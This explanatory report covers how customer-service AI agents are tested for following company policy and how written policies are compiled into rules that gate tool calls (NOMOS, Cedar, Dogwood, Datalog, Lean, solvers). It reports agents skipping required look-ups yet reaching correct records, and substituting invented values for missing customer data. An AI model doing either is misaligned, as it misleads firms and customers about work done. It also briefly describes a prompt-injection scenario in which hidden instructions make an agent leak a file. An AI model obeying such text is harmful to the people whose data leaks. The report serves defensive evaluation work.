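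These rates are far below CXBENCH's 80%, but the two tests measure different things. Rabinovich and colleagues counted only missing look-ups, not missing notices or confirmations. Their denominator also includes runs that ended with the wrong record. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar test to individual writes in runs that ended correctly. Without a guard, the agent had skipped a required look-up before 25.4% of airline writes and 47.6% of retail writes. The rate for telecoms was zero, but according to the paper, the test there was too easy for a pass to show that the agent followed good procedure.

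*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks finished runs against them. A firm could use such a tool to look for skipped steps in its own transcripts, but it would still have to check that the tool had extracted the right rules.

### Complicated rules and missing information

CXBENCH shows how often agents fail but gives less information about which conditions make failure likely. An older benchmark, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025; later renamed SOPBench), varied the rules systematically. It included each rule in words for the agent and in code for the grader. An action might depend on one condition, on several together, on any one of several, or on a chain of checks in a fixed order. The benchmark also varied which conditions were true, so in some cases the right response was to refuse.

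To pass, an agent had to break no rule, leave the right record and make every required check before acting, so an agent that guessed correctly without checking failed. On the 153 banking tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 71.9% and GPT-4o passed 64.7%. On the 130 healthcare tasks, GPT-4o passed 73.8% and Claude passed 39.2%. Good results at a bank are therefore weak evidence that a model will suit a clinic. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 91.5% of the healthcare tasks. Pass rates fell when the rules became more complicated or when customers tried to talk the agent out of following them.

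Agents also follow a policy less reliably when a tool fails or the customer leaves out information. JourneyBench, a benchmark that Balaji and colleagues built from their simulated support conversations, scores a conversation zero if the agent omits a tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order. Otherwise the score is the share of inputs that the agent got right. With the whole procedure in one prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.87 when the customer supplied everything and the tools worked. Its average fell to 0.51 when a tool failed and to 0.31 when the customer left out something the procedure needed. Agents with this design often continued when they should have stopped. Some replaced the missing information with an example from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer's was 720.

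The design that gives the agent one step at a time raised GPT-4o's average across all conditions from 0.56 to 0.72, and its average on loan applications from 0.65 to 0.78. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65 with this design, higher than GPT-4o with the single prompt. Given one step at a time, GPT-4o scored 0.86 when a tool failed, almost as high as when everything worked. But it scored only 0.53 when information was missing, so the design did not make the agent reliable. All of these models are about two years old, so the scores are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how a current agent would perform.

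### Succeeding every time

A bank's agent will handle the same kind of request thousands of times, so one success is weak evidence that it is reliable. Researchers therefore use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, where pass^1 is ordinary accuracy.

To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is then:

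pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts at a task, 35 of the 70 ways to choose four attempts avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 0.5. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power instead gives 0.59, and this shortcut overstates pass^4 on average.

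Reliability falls quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of passing eight attempts in a row. But an agent can also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks out of ten and always failing on the tenth, which gives it a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the firm can find the task it fails and give that task to staff.

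Even a perfect pass^8 can hide a step that the agent skips every time, if the grader looks only at the final record.

### From flight changes to bank accounts

The measure comes from τ-bench, which tested agents on simulated airline and retail customers in 2024. Sierra, which created the benchmark and sells customer-service agents, reports that early agents built on models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half the tasks. When given the same task eight times, they succeeded on all eight attempts only about 25% of the time.

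Those results are now out of date. A second version, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecoms tasks in that version. The third version, τ³-bench, followed in March 2026 and added banking and live voice conversations, according to Barres, one of its developers.

The banking tasks are much harder, partly because the policy is no longer in the prompt. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks that an agent has to solve by searching 698 documents about products, procedures and tools. An average task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. Some tools are named only in the documents, so the agent cannot use them until it finds their names. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to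 cancel it instead.

The best agent in the original tests, built on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. The highest pass^4 for any agent, meaning the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts, was 13.4%. An agent with a 25.5% chance of completing any task on each attempt would have a pass^4 of only about 0.4%. The agents therefore completed some tasks fairly reliably and repeatedly failed others.

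Shi and colleagues also placed the documents needed for each task directly in the prompt, so agents didn't have to search for them. This is closer to how many firms give an agent its policy. The best result rose to only 39.7%, with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents still misapplied policies or lost track of how the account had changed.

The best score has since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, so the top agents still fail about half the tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that a task counts as a success if the final database matches the expected one. A failure may therefore be an unfinished task rather than a broken rule, and some successes may be false passes.

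Patients usually book by phone, and speech adds its own errors. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reasoned before replying completed about 85% of tasks, and those that didn't completed about 54%. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. They most often went wrong when verifying identity, because one misheard letter in a name or email address could make every later step fail. By May, Barres reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text agents that don't reason first. A clinic should still test its agent on realistic calls, since a good result in text is weak evidence that the agent can find the right patient over a bad line.

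### Errors in the tests

Some failures come from errors in the benchmark. When Sierra released τ³-bench, it corrected older airline, retail and telecoms tasks that had wrong expected actions or ambiguous instructions. Many of the corrections came from an Amazon audit, and several came from Anthropic.

Such errors can change a score more than a new model does. *Provider: Google*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, gives the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned set. Faulty tests can also make an agent look too good. *TAU-bench Airline*, another page of the leaderboard, reports that one agent's results were removed because the examples used to instruct it included tasks from the test.

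Balaji and colleagues found that their simulated customers sometimes invented information or ended a conversation before the agent had finished the procedure. A grader could count either as the agent's failure.

Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked two language models to review the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave average scores of 3.5 and 4.5 for how well the expected behavior matched the customer's situation, and 5.3 and 3.8 for how well it matched the policy. The benchmark often specifies only the final result, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the reviewers deducted points for required steps missing from the description, so these scores do not mean that half the tasks are wrong.

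For a firm, the more important finding from Koren and colleagues is that fewer than half of the policy's rules were tested in at least three tasks. They counted a rule as tested when a customer asked for something it forbids, and the share was 31% or 46%, depending on the reviewer. An agent could therefore score well on the benchmark even though most of the policy had received little or no testing. A bank that builds its own test from common customer requests could easily have the same gap, because most customers never ask for anything the policy forbids.

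### Will better models solve the problem?

Models have improved so quickly that a firm might reasonably expect the next one to follow a prompt well enough. In two years the best τ-bench scores have risen from under 50% to 99% on telecoms, and the best banking score doubled within months. Models have also become better at following procedure, though most of that progress is invisible in the final records alone. In CXBENCH, GPT-4o-mini produced the right record in 62.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 did so in 64.2%, but the share of runs with both the right record and the right procedure rose from 2.5% to 20.8%.

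Consistency has not always improved as much as accuracy. The Princeton leaderboard scores consistency from 0 to 1, based on how closely repeated attempts at a task agree. On the cleaned airline tasks, accuracy rose from 71.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.81. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, but consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. A firm that upgrades its model may therefore get an agent that succeeds more often but is almost as unpredictable as before.

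Skipped look-ups don't seem to follow general ability either. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest total failure rate in the tests by Rabinovich and colleagues, at 23%, yet 14% of its runs with writes were near-misses. GPT-oss-120b failed 40% of tasks but had a near-miss rate of 8.6%. These near-miss rates represent only 12 and 8 runs, so they don't establish that better models skip more checks. But they give no sign that models stop skipping checks as they improve. An agent that correctly guesses that the customer is honest gets the right record without checking, so developers who test only the final record have no reason to correct the agent.

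The newest models may do considerably better. Yu and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra as agents, and the rise from 2.5% to 20.8% suggests that their results could soon be out of date. But even an agent that matched the 99.3% telecoms score would get about 42 calls wrong each day if it took 6,000 calls a day, the volume that Observe.AI's systems handle. That count would not include calls in which it reached the right record after skipping a required step.

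## How is a written policy turned into rules a program can enforce?

A gate can stop an agent from skipping a required step only if someone has first turned the policy into conditions a program can check. A clerk understands "the disputed transaction is theirs", but a coded version of that rule must specify which tool calls it covers, where to find the transaction's owner, and what to do if no owner is found. Programmers can write these rules by hand, but policies are long and change often, so several research teams and vendors now use language models to draft them. The drafting happens before the agent goes live, so people can correct the rules before they affect a customer.

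### The five fields of a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler with a particularly simple rule format. Each rule is a tuple, (id, type, tools, predicate, clause):

- The id is a name for the rule, which appears in the log when the rule blocks a call.
- The type is either FORBIDDEN or PRECONDITION.
- The tools are the tool calls that the rule guards.
- The predicate is a named condition that is true or false of a proposed call, such as "the transaction belongs to this customer".
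- The clause is the policy sentence behind the rule, copied word for word.

The clause lets a compliance officer trace a blocked call back to the wording of the firm's policy. A separate function, the evaluator, checks whether the predicate is true, and the rule, which contains no code, links the result to a set of tools.

A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a PRECONDITION blocks a call until its predicate is true. When every fact is available, a firm can write most rules either way. For example, a bank could forbid disputes over transactions that belong to someone else, or require that the transaction belong to the customer.

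The choice between a prohibition and a precondition matters when a fact is missing. Suppose a customer disputes a transaction while the system that stores account ownership is down. A rule that prohibits disputing someone else's transaction would let the dispute through, because nothing shows that the transaction belongs to someone else. A precondition that the transaction must belong to the customer would block the dispute, because ownership can't be confirmed. The precondition is fail-closed, meaning that it denies a call when the evidence it needs is missing or malformed. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

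The type alone doesn't guarantee this behavior. In NOMOS's rules for online shopping, the clause on verifying the customer's identity became a prohibition with the predicate user_not_authenticated. That rule is fail-closed only if the evaluator treats a missing login as "not authenticated". Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the company behind NOMOS has published its rules but not its evaluators.

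### From document to rules in four passes

NOMOS calls its first pass PARSE. An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.

EXTRACT is the only pass that uses a language model. For each clause, the model proposes rules of the form "block when...", filling in a condition from a fixed list and naming the tools to guard. The compiler, not the model, assigns each rule's type (FORBIDDEN or PRECONDITION) by looking up the condition in its vocabulary.

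This restriction prevents rules that do the opposite of what the policy intends. Policies often describe what customers may do, but a gate needs rules for what to block. The airline policy in τ²-bench, for example, lets a customer cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is business class, or their insurance covers the reason. The correct rule blocks a cancellation when none of these conditions holds. A model that copies the conditions without negating them would write a rule that blocks exactly the customers who have a right to cancel. An earlier version of NOMOS let the model write rules freely and produced reversed rules of this kind in one domain. They disappeared once the model had to choose from the list.

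The model's answers also vary between runs, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. NOMOS therefore runs the extraction five times and keeps what a majority of the runs agree on. It counts votes separately for each combination of type, predicate and tool, so a rule can keep its guard on one tool and lose it on another. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not a misreading that the model repeats every time.

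The third pass, RESOLVE, checks each proposal before the votes are in. It uses no language model and does not consult the policy again. For each proposal, it

1. rejects any condition that is not in the vocabulary;
2. rejects a predicate that depends on a tool the firm doesn't have;
3. removes any guarded tools that do not exist;
4. limits confirmation rules to writes, so that the agent needn't ask permission to look something up;
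5. removes tools that lack the input the predicate examines;
6. removes tools that the agent needs in order to satisfy the rule.

If no tools remain, RESOLVE rejects the proposal. The last step prevents a deadlock in which the agent must authenticate the customer before calling the tool that authenticates customers. These checks can show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy's meaning.

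MATERIALIZE, the final pass, writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences and reports every rejection and repair. For the airline policy, 79 proposals became ten rules. 42 of the proposals were duplicates that NOMOS merged, as expected from five runs over the same document.

For example, given the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model proposes a rule that blocks update_reservation_flights, the tool that changes flights, when the cabin is basic economy. RESOLVE confirms that the vocabulary contains the predicate cabin_is_basic_economy, that the tool exists, and that it takes a reservation number, which the predicate needs to find the cabin. It also confirms that no other rule contradicts the proposed one. MATERIALIZE then outputs the rule as AIR-AUTO-FBD-03, where FBD stands for forbidden, with the original sentence attached.

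### What people still write by hand

People have to prepare the vocabulary, which in NOMOS consists of 34 predicates for the three τ²-bench domains, each of which needs an evaluator. They also fill in two tables, one listing the tools that can satisfy each predicate and the other listing the inputs each predicate examines. The compiler takes the tools' names and inputs from their technical descriptions, and it also needs information on which tools perform writes.

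Much of the policy's logic can end up in this handwritten part. For example, a single predicate, cancellation_ineligible, covers all four grounds for canceling a flight. The language model only recognizes that the clause calls for this predicate and that the rule should restrict the cancellation tool. It doesn't work out how to calculate the 24 hours or which reasons the insurance covers. "Compiling" a policy therefore partly means matching its sentences to checks that somebody has already programmed.

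With this division of work, a bank's engineers can test the ownership check once and reuse it whenever the policy changes. But a policy can introduce a condition that nobody anticipated. If the vocabulary has no predicate for ownership, for example, the model must either leave out rule 2 or pick a predicate that means something else.

The firm also needs a policy specific enough to turn into rules a program can enforce. AgentDojo, a set of tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, came without policies, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote one for each of its four settings. Their first banking policy required a separate confirmation from the customer. The test customers give only one instruction and so could not confirm separately, and the team rewrote the clause. A firm may find similar conflicts between its written procedure and what its customers can do in a chat or phone call.

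### The ATM dispute in compiled form

The first three rules for the $40 dispute could look like this in NOMOS's format. The tool and predicate names are illustrative.

| id | type | tools | predicate | clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATM-1 | PRECONDITION | look_up_transaction, draft_dispute, submit_dispute | customer_authenticated | "The customer has authenticated" |
| ATM-2 | PRECONDITION | draft_dispute, submit_dispute | transaction_belongs_to_customer | "The disputed transaction is theirs" |
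| ATM-3 | PRECONDITION | submit_dispute | exact_draft_confirmed | "The customer confirms the exact draft before it goes on file" |

The predicate customer_authenticated is checked against a record from the bank's login system that this customer has proved who they are, rather than against the call's inputs. The tool that reads the session must stay off the list of guarded tools, because otherwise the agent could never obtain that record.

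For transaction_belongs_to_customer, the evaluator takes the transaction number from the proposed call and looks up the owner in the bank's system. The policy doesn't say what "theirs" means for a joint account, or for a relative who has a second card. A clerk might settle this case by case, but the evaluator's programmer needs the bank to decide in advance.

The predicate exact_draft_confirmed must compare the transaction, merchant, amount and reason in the submission with a stored copy of the draft the customer approved. If the customer approved $40 and the agent submits $60, the predicate is false and the gate blocks the dispute, even though the customer said yes. The approval should also expire. In NOMOS, each attempted write uses up the confirmation, so the agent has to ask again if the first attempt fails.

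All three predicates depend on trusted evidence, which the gate accepts only from the firm's systems or the customer, never from the agent. An agent can't satisfy ATM-3 by writing "the customer has confirmed". Rule 4, the notice about written confirmation, is harder to compile because it concerns what the agent tells the customer.

### Python guards

Instead of using a fixed vocabulary, a firm can have a language model write the checks as Python code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. IBM's researchers later used ToolGuard, a program based on it, to find skipped look-ups in finished conversations.

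The model first lists the policy statements that apply to each tool, with the sentences they come from. It sets aside statements that a program couldn't check before the tool call and explains why, so that an expert can review them. For each remaining statement, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't, which become software tests. A model then writes a Python function for each statement and revises it until it passes the tests or reaches a limit on attempts. An expert can review both the list of statements and the finished code.

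Python can express nearly any condition a program can compute. A guard can compare dates, count passengers or call a read-only tool to see whether a flight has enough seats. But reviewers have to read code. For the airline tests, the framework of data types and empty functions alone came to more than 800 lines. A compliance officer could review NOMOS's ten airline rules in a few minutes, though that wouldn't include the evaluators behind them.

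Python guards can check a customer's confirmation only if they have access to the conversation. In Zwerdling and colleagues' design, each guard receives the conversation as an input. But *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that guards generated with the public code don't receive it, so they can't check the process. This matters outside research because Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that uses ToolGuard to generate guards for agents. A bank that wants to enforce rule 3 this way should first test whether the guards have access to the customer's approval.

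### Datalog and the history of events

Some rules depend on how earlier events are connected. Suppose an insurer's agent opens a repair estimate from an unknown sender, reads a customer's file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Each step could be legitimate, but together they could mean that hidden instructions in the estimate are causing the agent to leak the file.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write such rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE (first circulated as PCAS), records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links from each event to the later events it may have influenced. One Datalog rule marks the estimate as untrusted, and another marks anything that depends on a marked event. The second rule can apply to its own results, so it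 follows the influence through any number of steps. A third rule blocks any outside email that depends on both untrusted and sensitive material.

The ownership rule for the ATM dispute is much simpler:

```
Deny(a) :- SubmitDispute(a, t), not OwnedByCustomer(t).
```

This rule denies action *a* if *a* submits a dispute about transaction *t* and the system can't establish that the customer owns *t*. Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the available facts as false, so a missing ownership record leads to a denial.

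The same principle can also let a call through. One of FORGE's airline rules denies a cancellation if the agent has retrieved the reservation and no ground for canceling applies. If the agent hasn't retrieved the reservation, the first condition is false and the rule doesn't block the cancellation, so the policy needs another rule that requires the look-up. As with NOMOS's prohibitions, whoever writes the rules has to consider what happens when each fact is missing.

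FORGE can use a language model to translate a policy into Datalog, though Palumbo and colleagues stress that the translation carries no guarantee and needs checking. At run time, FORGE needs the event graph and a Datalog engine but no language model, although policy authors can connect a classifier. The engine always returns a verdict, whereas a faulty Python function can run forever.

### Cedar

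Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for deciding who may do what. Its rules permit or forbid an action by a given user or program on a given resource, and they can add conditions on the details of the request. Rule 2 might become:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"submit_dispute", resource)
when { context.transactionOwner == context.authenticatedCustomer };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. If a bank wrote a separate permit for each of its three rules, any authenticated customer could dispute anyone's transaction, because one matching permit would be enough. The bank has to put all three conditions into one permit, or write rules that forbid the submission unless each condition holds.

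Cedar skips any rule that needs a missing value. This is safe for a permit rule, because skipping it grants no access, but skipping a forbid rule can let through a request the rule was meant to block. A forbid rule should therefore also test whether the value is present.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to generate Cedar rules automatically from a written policy. A program turns the tools' technical descriptions into a schema, which defines the actions and data that rules may mention. A language model then drafts the rules. Cedar's software checks them for syntax errors, references outside the schema, contradictions and rules with no effect. It returns any errors to the model, which gets up to three retries. A second model judges whether the rules match the policy's meaning. The researchers tested this method on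 an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had written checks for 23 of those rules by hand, and the automated method covered more.

AWS sells a similar service. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could describe a rule in ordinary language and have the service convert it to Cedar. A gateway between the agent and its tools then checks each request against the rules. Security and compliance staff can change the rules without editing the agent's code.

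Cedar is easier to analyze than Python because it can express less. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives this as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents. A program can always determine how two Cedar policies differ in what they allow. Before an update, a bank could use this comparison to check that a rule about address changes doesn't accidentally allow transfers too.

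Cedar evaluates each request on its own and keeps no history. Mondl and colleagues describe this as a limitation for agents that must act in a set order. Other software can keep the history and pass a summary to Cedar with each request, but then enforcing part of the policy depends on that software.

### Dogwood: order and cumulative limits

In August 2026 AWS introduced Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. Any valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that policy writers start with an ordinary permit or forbid rule and put the conditions about earlier events in a separate block.

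The language has four main operations, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. "Formerly within" tests whether an event happened during a given period, and "since within" tests whether a condition has held since an event. "Count" and "sum" add up events, so a bank could limit an agent to three address changes or $500 in fee refunds.

One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only if the agent received the balance of the destination account within the past hour. This would block an agent that skipped the look-up, which is the kind of near-miss that the IBM researchers counted. The rule doesn't check whether the customer owns the account or has approved the transfer. If it required only that the agent had requested the balance, an agent that sends several calls at once could send the request and the transfer together.

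A limit covers only one session because the rules can't use events from other sessions. The gateway groups requests by a session ID that the firm's software sends with each one. If every phone call gets a new ID, a customer who calls three times could receive $1,500 under the $500 limit. The history contains only requests made through the gateway, so it wouldn't include a customer's "yes" in a chat. To enforce rule 3, the bank would need its confirmation screen to record the approval through the gateway.

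Rules that depend on earlier events have other drawbacks. *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (Wiggers, InfoQ, 2026) reports that checks can slow down as the log of events grows, and that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on them. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for that reason. A firm could keep most rules in plain Cedar and use Dogwood only where order or totals matter. AgentCore supports Dogwood, but the public reference software for running Dogwood isn't ready for production.

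### Solvers and proofs

An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any set of values can satisfy a group of logical and arithmetic conditions. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) expresses the airline policy as such conditions. Before each guarded call, a language model extracts the relevant values, such as the booking time and the type of ticket, from the conversation and the proposed call. The solver then checks whether the call could comply with the policy, and if it could, the call goes ahead.

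This test is dangerous when information is missing. Suppose the policy requires the transaction's owner to be the customer, but the model doesn't extract an owner. The solver can then satisfy the condition by setting the owner to the customer. The model could also extract a false value from something the agent said earlier, and the solver may then reason correctly from that false value.

Winston and colleagues also had difficulty translating the policy. When they asked a model to write the conditions directly, its output was full of errors. Feeding those errors back to the model fixed the syntax, but many conditions were still missing. An AWS tool produced a much fuller version of about 600 lines. It included the rule that customers could cancel within 24 hours but left out the requirement that later cancellations have another valid reason. The team had to correct the final version by hand.

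Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that AWS has since put automated reasoning into Greenlight, a product announced in December, to block tool calls that violate a company's policies. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, describes the result as "mathematical certainty". In any such system, the certainty covers only the rules and facts that the reasoning starts from.

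*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical proof to check the compiled rule before the agent goes live. A language model writes a Python function and a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what it guarantees afterwards. For rule 2, the guarantee might be that the function returns "allow" only if the owner and the customer are the same. A verification program called Nagini then tries to prove that the code meets the contract, and the model revises its work if the proof fails.

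The proof rules out certain programming errors for every possible input, which ordinary tests can't do. But a model wrote both the function and the contract, and it may have misread the policy the same way in each. VeriGuard therefore asks the user to resolve ambiguities first. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation, which a bank shouldn't allow for a question such as who owns a joint account. VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to fill in the function's inputs. *interwhen* (2026) similarly has a model write a specification, a program and a proof that they match, using Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs.

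Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy itself in Lean 4. Their rules come in three kinds. Permits say which actions the agent may take, requirements add conditions, and forbids block actions outright. LeanGuard allows a call only under this condition:

allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no error occurs)

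A bank can therefore write its three ATM rules as separate requirements, and no permit can override them, however broad. This avoids the problem with separate permits in Cedar. LeanGuard also distinguishes a false condition from one it can't evaluate, and it denies the call if any relevant evidence is missing or malformed, so policy writers don't have to work out how a missing fact affects each rule, as they do with Datalog.

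LeanGuard's rules can refer to the previous event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held since some event. They can limit the search to one customer, conversation or record. LeanGuard ties a customer's approval to the exact proposal and the state of the record at that moment, and the approval works only once. This is very close to what rule 3 requires.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks the proof when the firm builds the policy, so the check adds no work to each call. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the written document. An AI tool drafted the policies for the airline, retail and telecoms tests, and people corrected them. The policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines, which few compliance officers could review without help. The Lean-Agent Protocol, an earlier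 proposal for financial agents, also uses Lean 4.

### Choosing a language

| Language | What its rules can express | What the gate needs for each call | Language model at each call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS rules | Conditions from a fixed vocabulary | Stored facts and an evaluator for each predicate | No |
| Python guards | Almost anything a programmer can write | The call, read-only access to records and, for some rules, the conversation | No |
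| Datalog (FORGE) | Relations between facts, including chains of influence | A graph of earlier events and a Datalog engine | Only if the author adds one |
| Cedar | Who may call which tool, and with what inputs | The request and facts about it | No |
| Dogwood | The same as Cedar, plus order, time limits, counts and sums | The request and a log of the session | No |
| SMT conditions | Logical and arithmetic conditions | A solver and the values it needs | Yes, to extract the values |
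| Python with contracts (VeriGuard) | Conditions in code that a verifier can check | The function's inputs | Yes, to fill in the inputs |
| Lean 4 (LeanGuard) | Programmed conditions, plus order and time limits | Current records and a log of earlier events | No |

For rules 1 and 2 of the ATM dispute, the choice of language matters less than access to the facts. Any of these languages can compare an account's owner with the authenticated customer if the bank's systems supply both values. Rule 3 narrows the choice because the gate has to check the request against exactly what the customer approved earlier, and plain Cedar would need other software to do that.

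A language model in the gate brings back some of the unpredictability that compiled rules are supposed to remove, so it is harder to justify when the firm already has the facts in a database. But some facts, such as a traveler's reason for canceling, exist only in ordinary language. *Sapien* (2026) checks the order of calls and their data with fixed rules, and sends only conditions written in ordinary language to a model. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a model to label text from tools, then evaluates the call with fixed logic. Firms can sometimes avoid needing a model by changing the form. If travelers choose their reason from a list, the gate can check a code.

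## How can a firm tell that the compiled rules match the policy?

If a rule is mistranslated, a gate repeats the error with every customer, whereas an agent working from a prompt might make the same mistake only now and then. Suppose a programmer at a bank codes Regulation E's 60-day limit for reporting an error to run from the transaction instead of the statement. A customer withdrew cash on June 2 and the bank sent the statement on June 30, so she has until August 29 to report an error, but the gate will refuse her dispute from August 2 onward.

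A program can find some bad rules without interpreting the policy, because those rules could never work under any policy. A rule that works but enforces the wrong thing is harder to find. To catch it, a firm needs good tests, recorded conversations or a reader who knows both the policy and the tools.

### Rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi counted the defects in the rules that a language model proposed when NOMOS compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. They found structural defects, meaning faults visible from the rule and the list of tools alone, in 29 of the 79 airline proposals and 7 of the 53 retail proposals.

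| Defect | Example | What NOMOS does | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | A login rule blocks the login tools | Removes those tools from the rule | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a look-up | The customer has to approve a flight-status check | Keeps only the tools that write | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an input the tool lacks | A rule about the list of items in an order guards the tool that changes its address | Removes the tool, and rejects the rule if none is left | 8 | 1 |
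| Nothing can satisfy the condition | A login rule applies to an airline agent that has no login tool | Rejects the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule guards every tool | A rule about compensation also covers look-ups | Rejects the rule if it cannot narrow the list | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The login rule would have done the most damage. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated. This included the two tools that find a customer by email address or by name and zip code, which are the only ways to authenticate anyone, so no customer could have got past the first step. NOMOS exempted those two tools and kept the rule for ten others.

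In the airline compilation, NOMOS repaired 5 of the 29 defective proposals and rejected 24. It dropped three more proposals because too few of the five runs agreed on them. After it merged duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules were left to enforce.

The team also ran the compiler on a fresh set of proposals with all of these checks switched off. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. Proposals from a stronger model still need checking. A frontier model proposed 91 airline rules, six of which read an input that the tool did not have. Another required a login before any of the airline's 14 tools and would have refused every call, yet it got through compilation. NOMOS dropped it only when the gate loaded the rules, because most of the checks are repeated at that point.

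Most of these defects make the gate block too much, so somebody would notice them quickly. A mismatched input name can also make it block too little. In the team's tests on AgentDojo, one prohibition looked for an input called "recipient", but the email tool's input is called "recipients". The predicate was therefore always false, and the gate let every email through. In the office-work tests, five of the six rule-tool pairings were inactive for similar reasons, and attacks succeeded about as often with the gate (7.7%) as without it (7.3%). The team then added a check that compares the input names in the rules with those in the tools.

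All these checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss two rules that block each other. Suppose a clinic's agent may not open a patient's record until it has verified the caller, and may not verify the caller until it has opened the record, which contains the date of birth it needs. Neither rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it, so both pass the checks. Yu, Kim and Choi built a pair like this from NOMOS's own predicates, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error. A clinic would find the deadlock as soon as it ran one ordinary booking through the gate, so it has good reason to run at least one of every kind of task before launch.

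### Replaying old conversations

During development, the NOMOS team also compiled a telecoms policy with the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned it into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The reversed rule passed every structural check because the tool existed and had the right inputs.

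The team caught the reversed rule by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task without a gate, and computing which of its calls the compiled rules would have refused. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. About half of the successful conversations contained such a request, so a live gate would have blocked much legitimate work.

The same rule also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. It blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool, and it made sense there because a customer with an overdue bill shouldn't get the line back. The right fix was therefore to keep the rule but remove one tool from its list.

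Replay takes almost no computation, because the gate makes its decisions without a language model and the conversations already exist. But somebody has to interpret the refusals. NOMOS flags a rule on a given tool if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls. The team chose this threshold with the telecoms case in mind. No airline or retail rule reached it, although the airline's confirmation rule came close by refusing 5 of 6 bookings. Most of the refusals in these two domains were intended, because the agent had used one "yes" for two writes and NOMOS requires a separate confirmation for each.

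The method assumes that most calls in a successful conversation were legitimate. The false passes in CXBENCH show that this assumption can be weak when success means only the right final record. A high refusal rate can therefore mean a bad rule or a careless agent, so a compliance officer should read some of the refused calls before anyone changes the rule.

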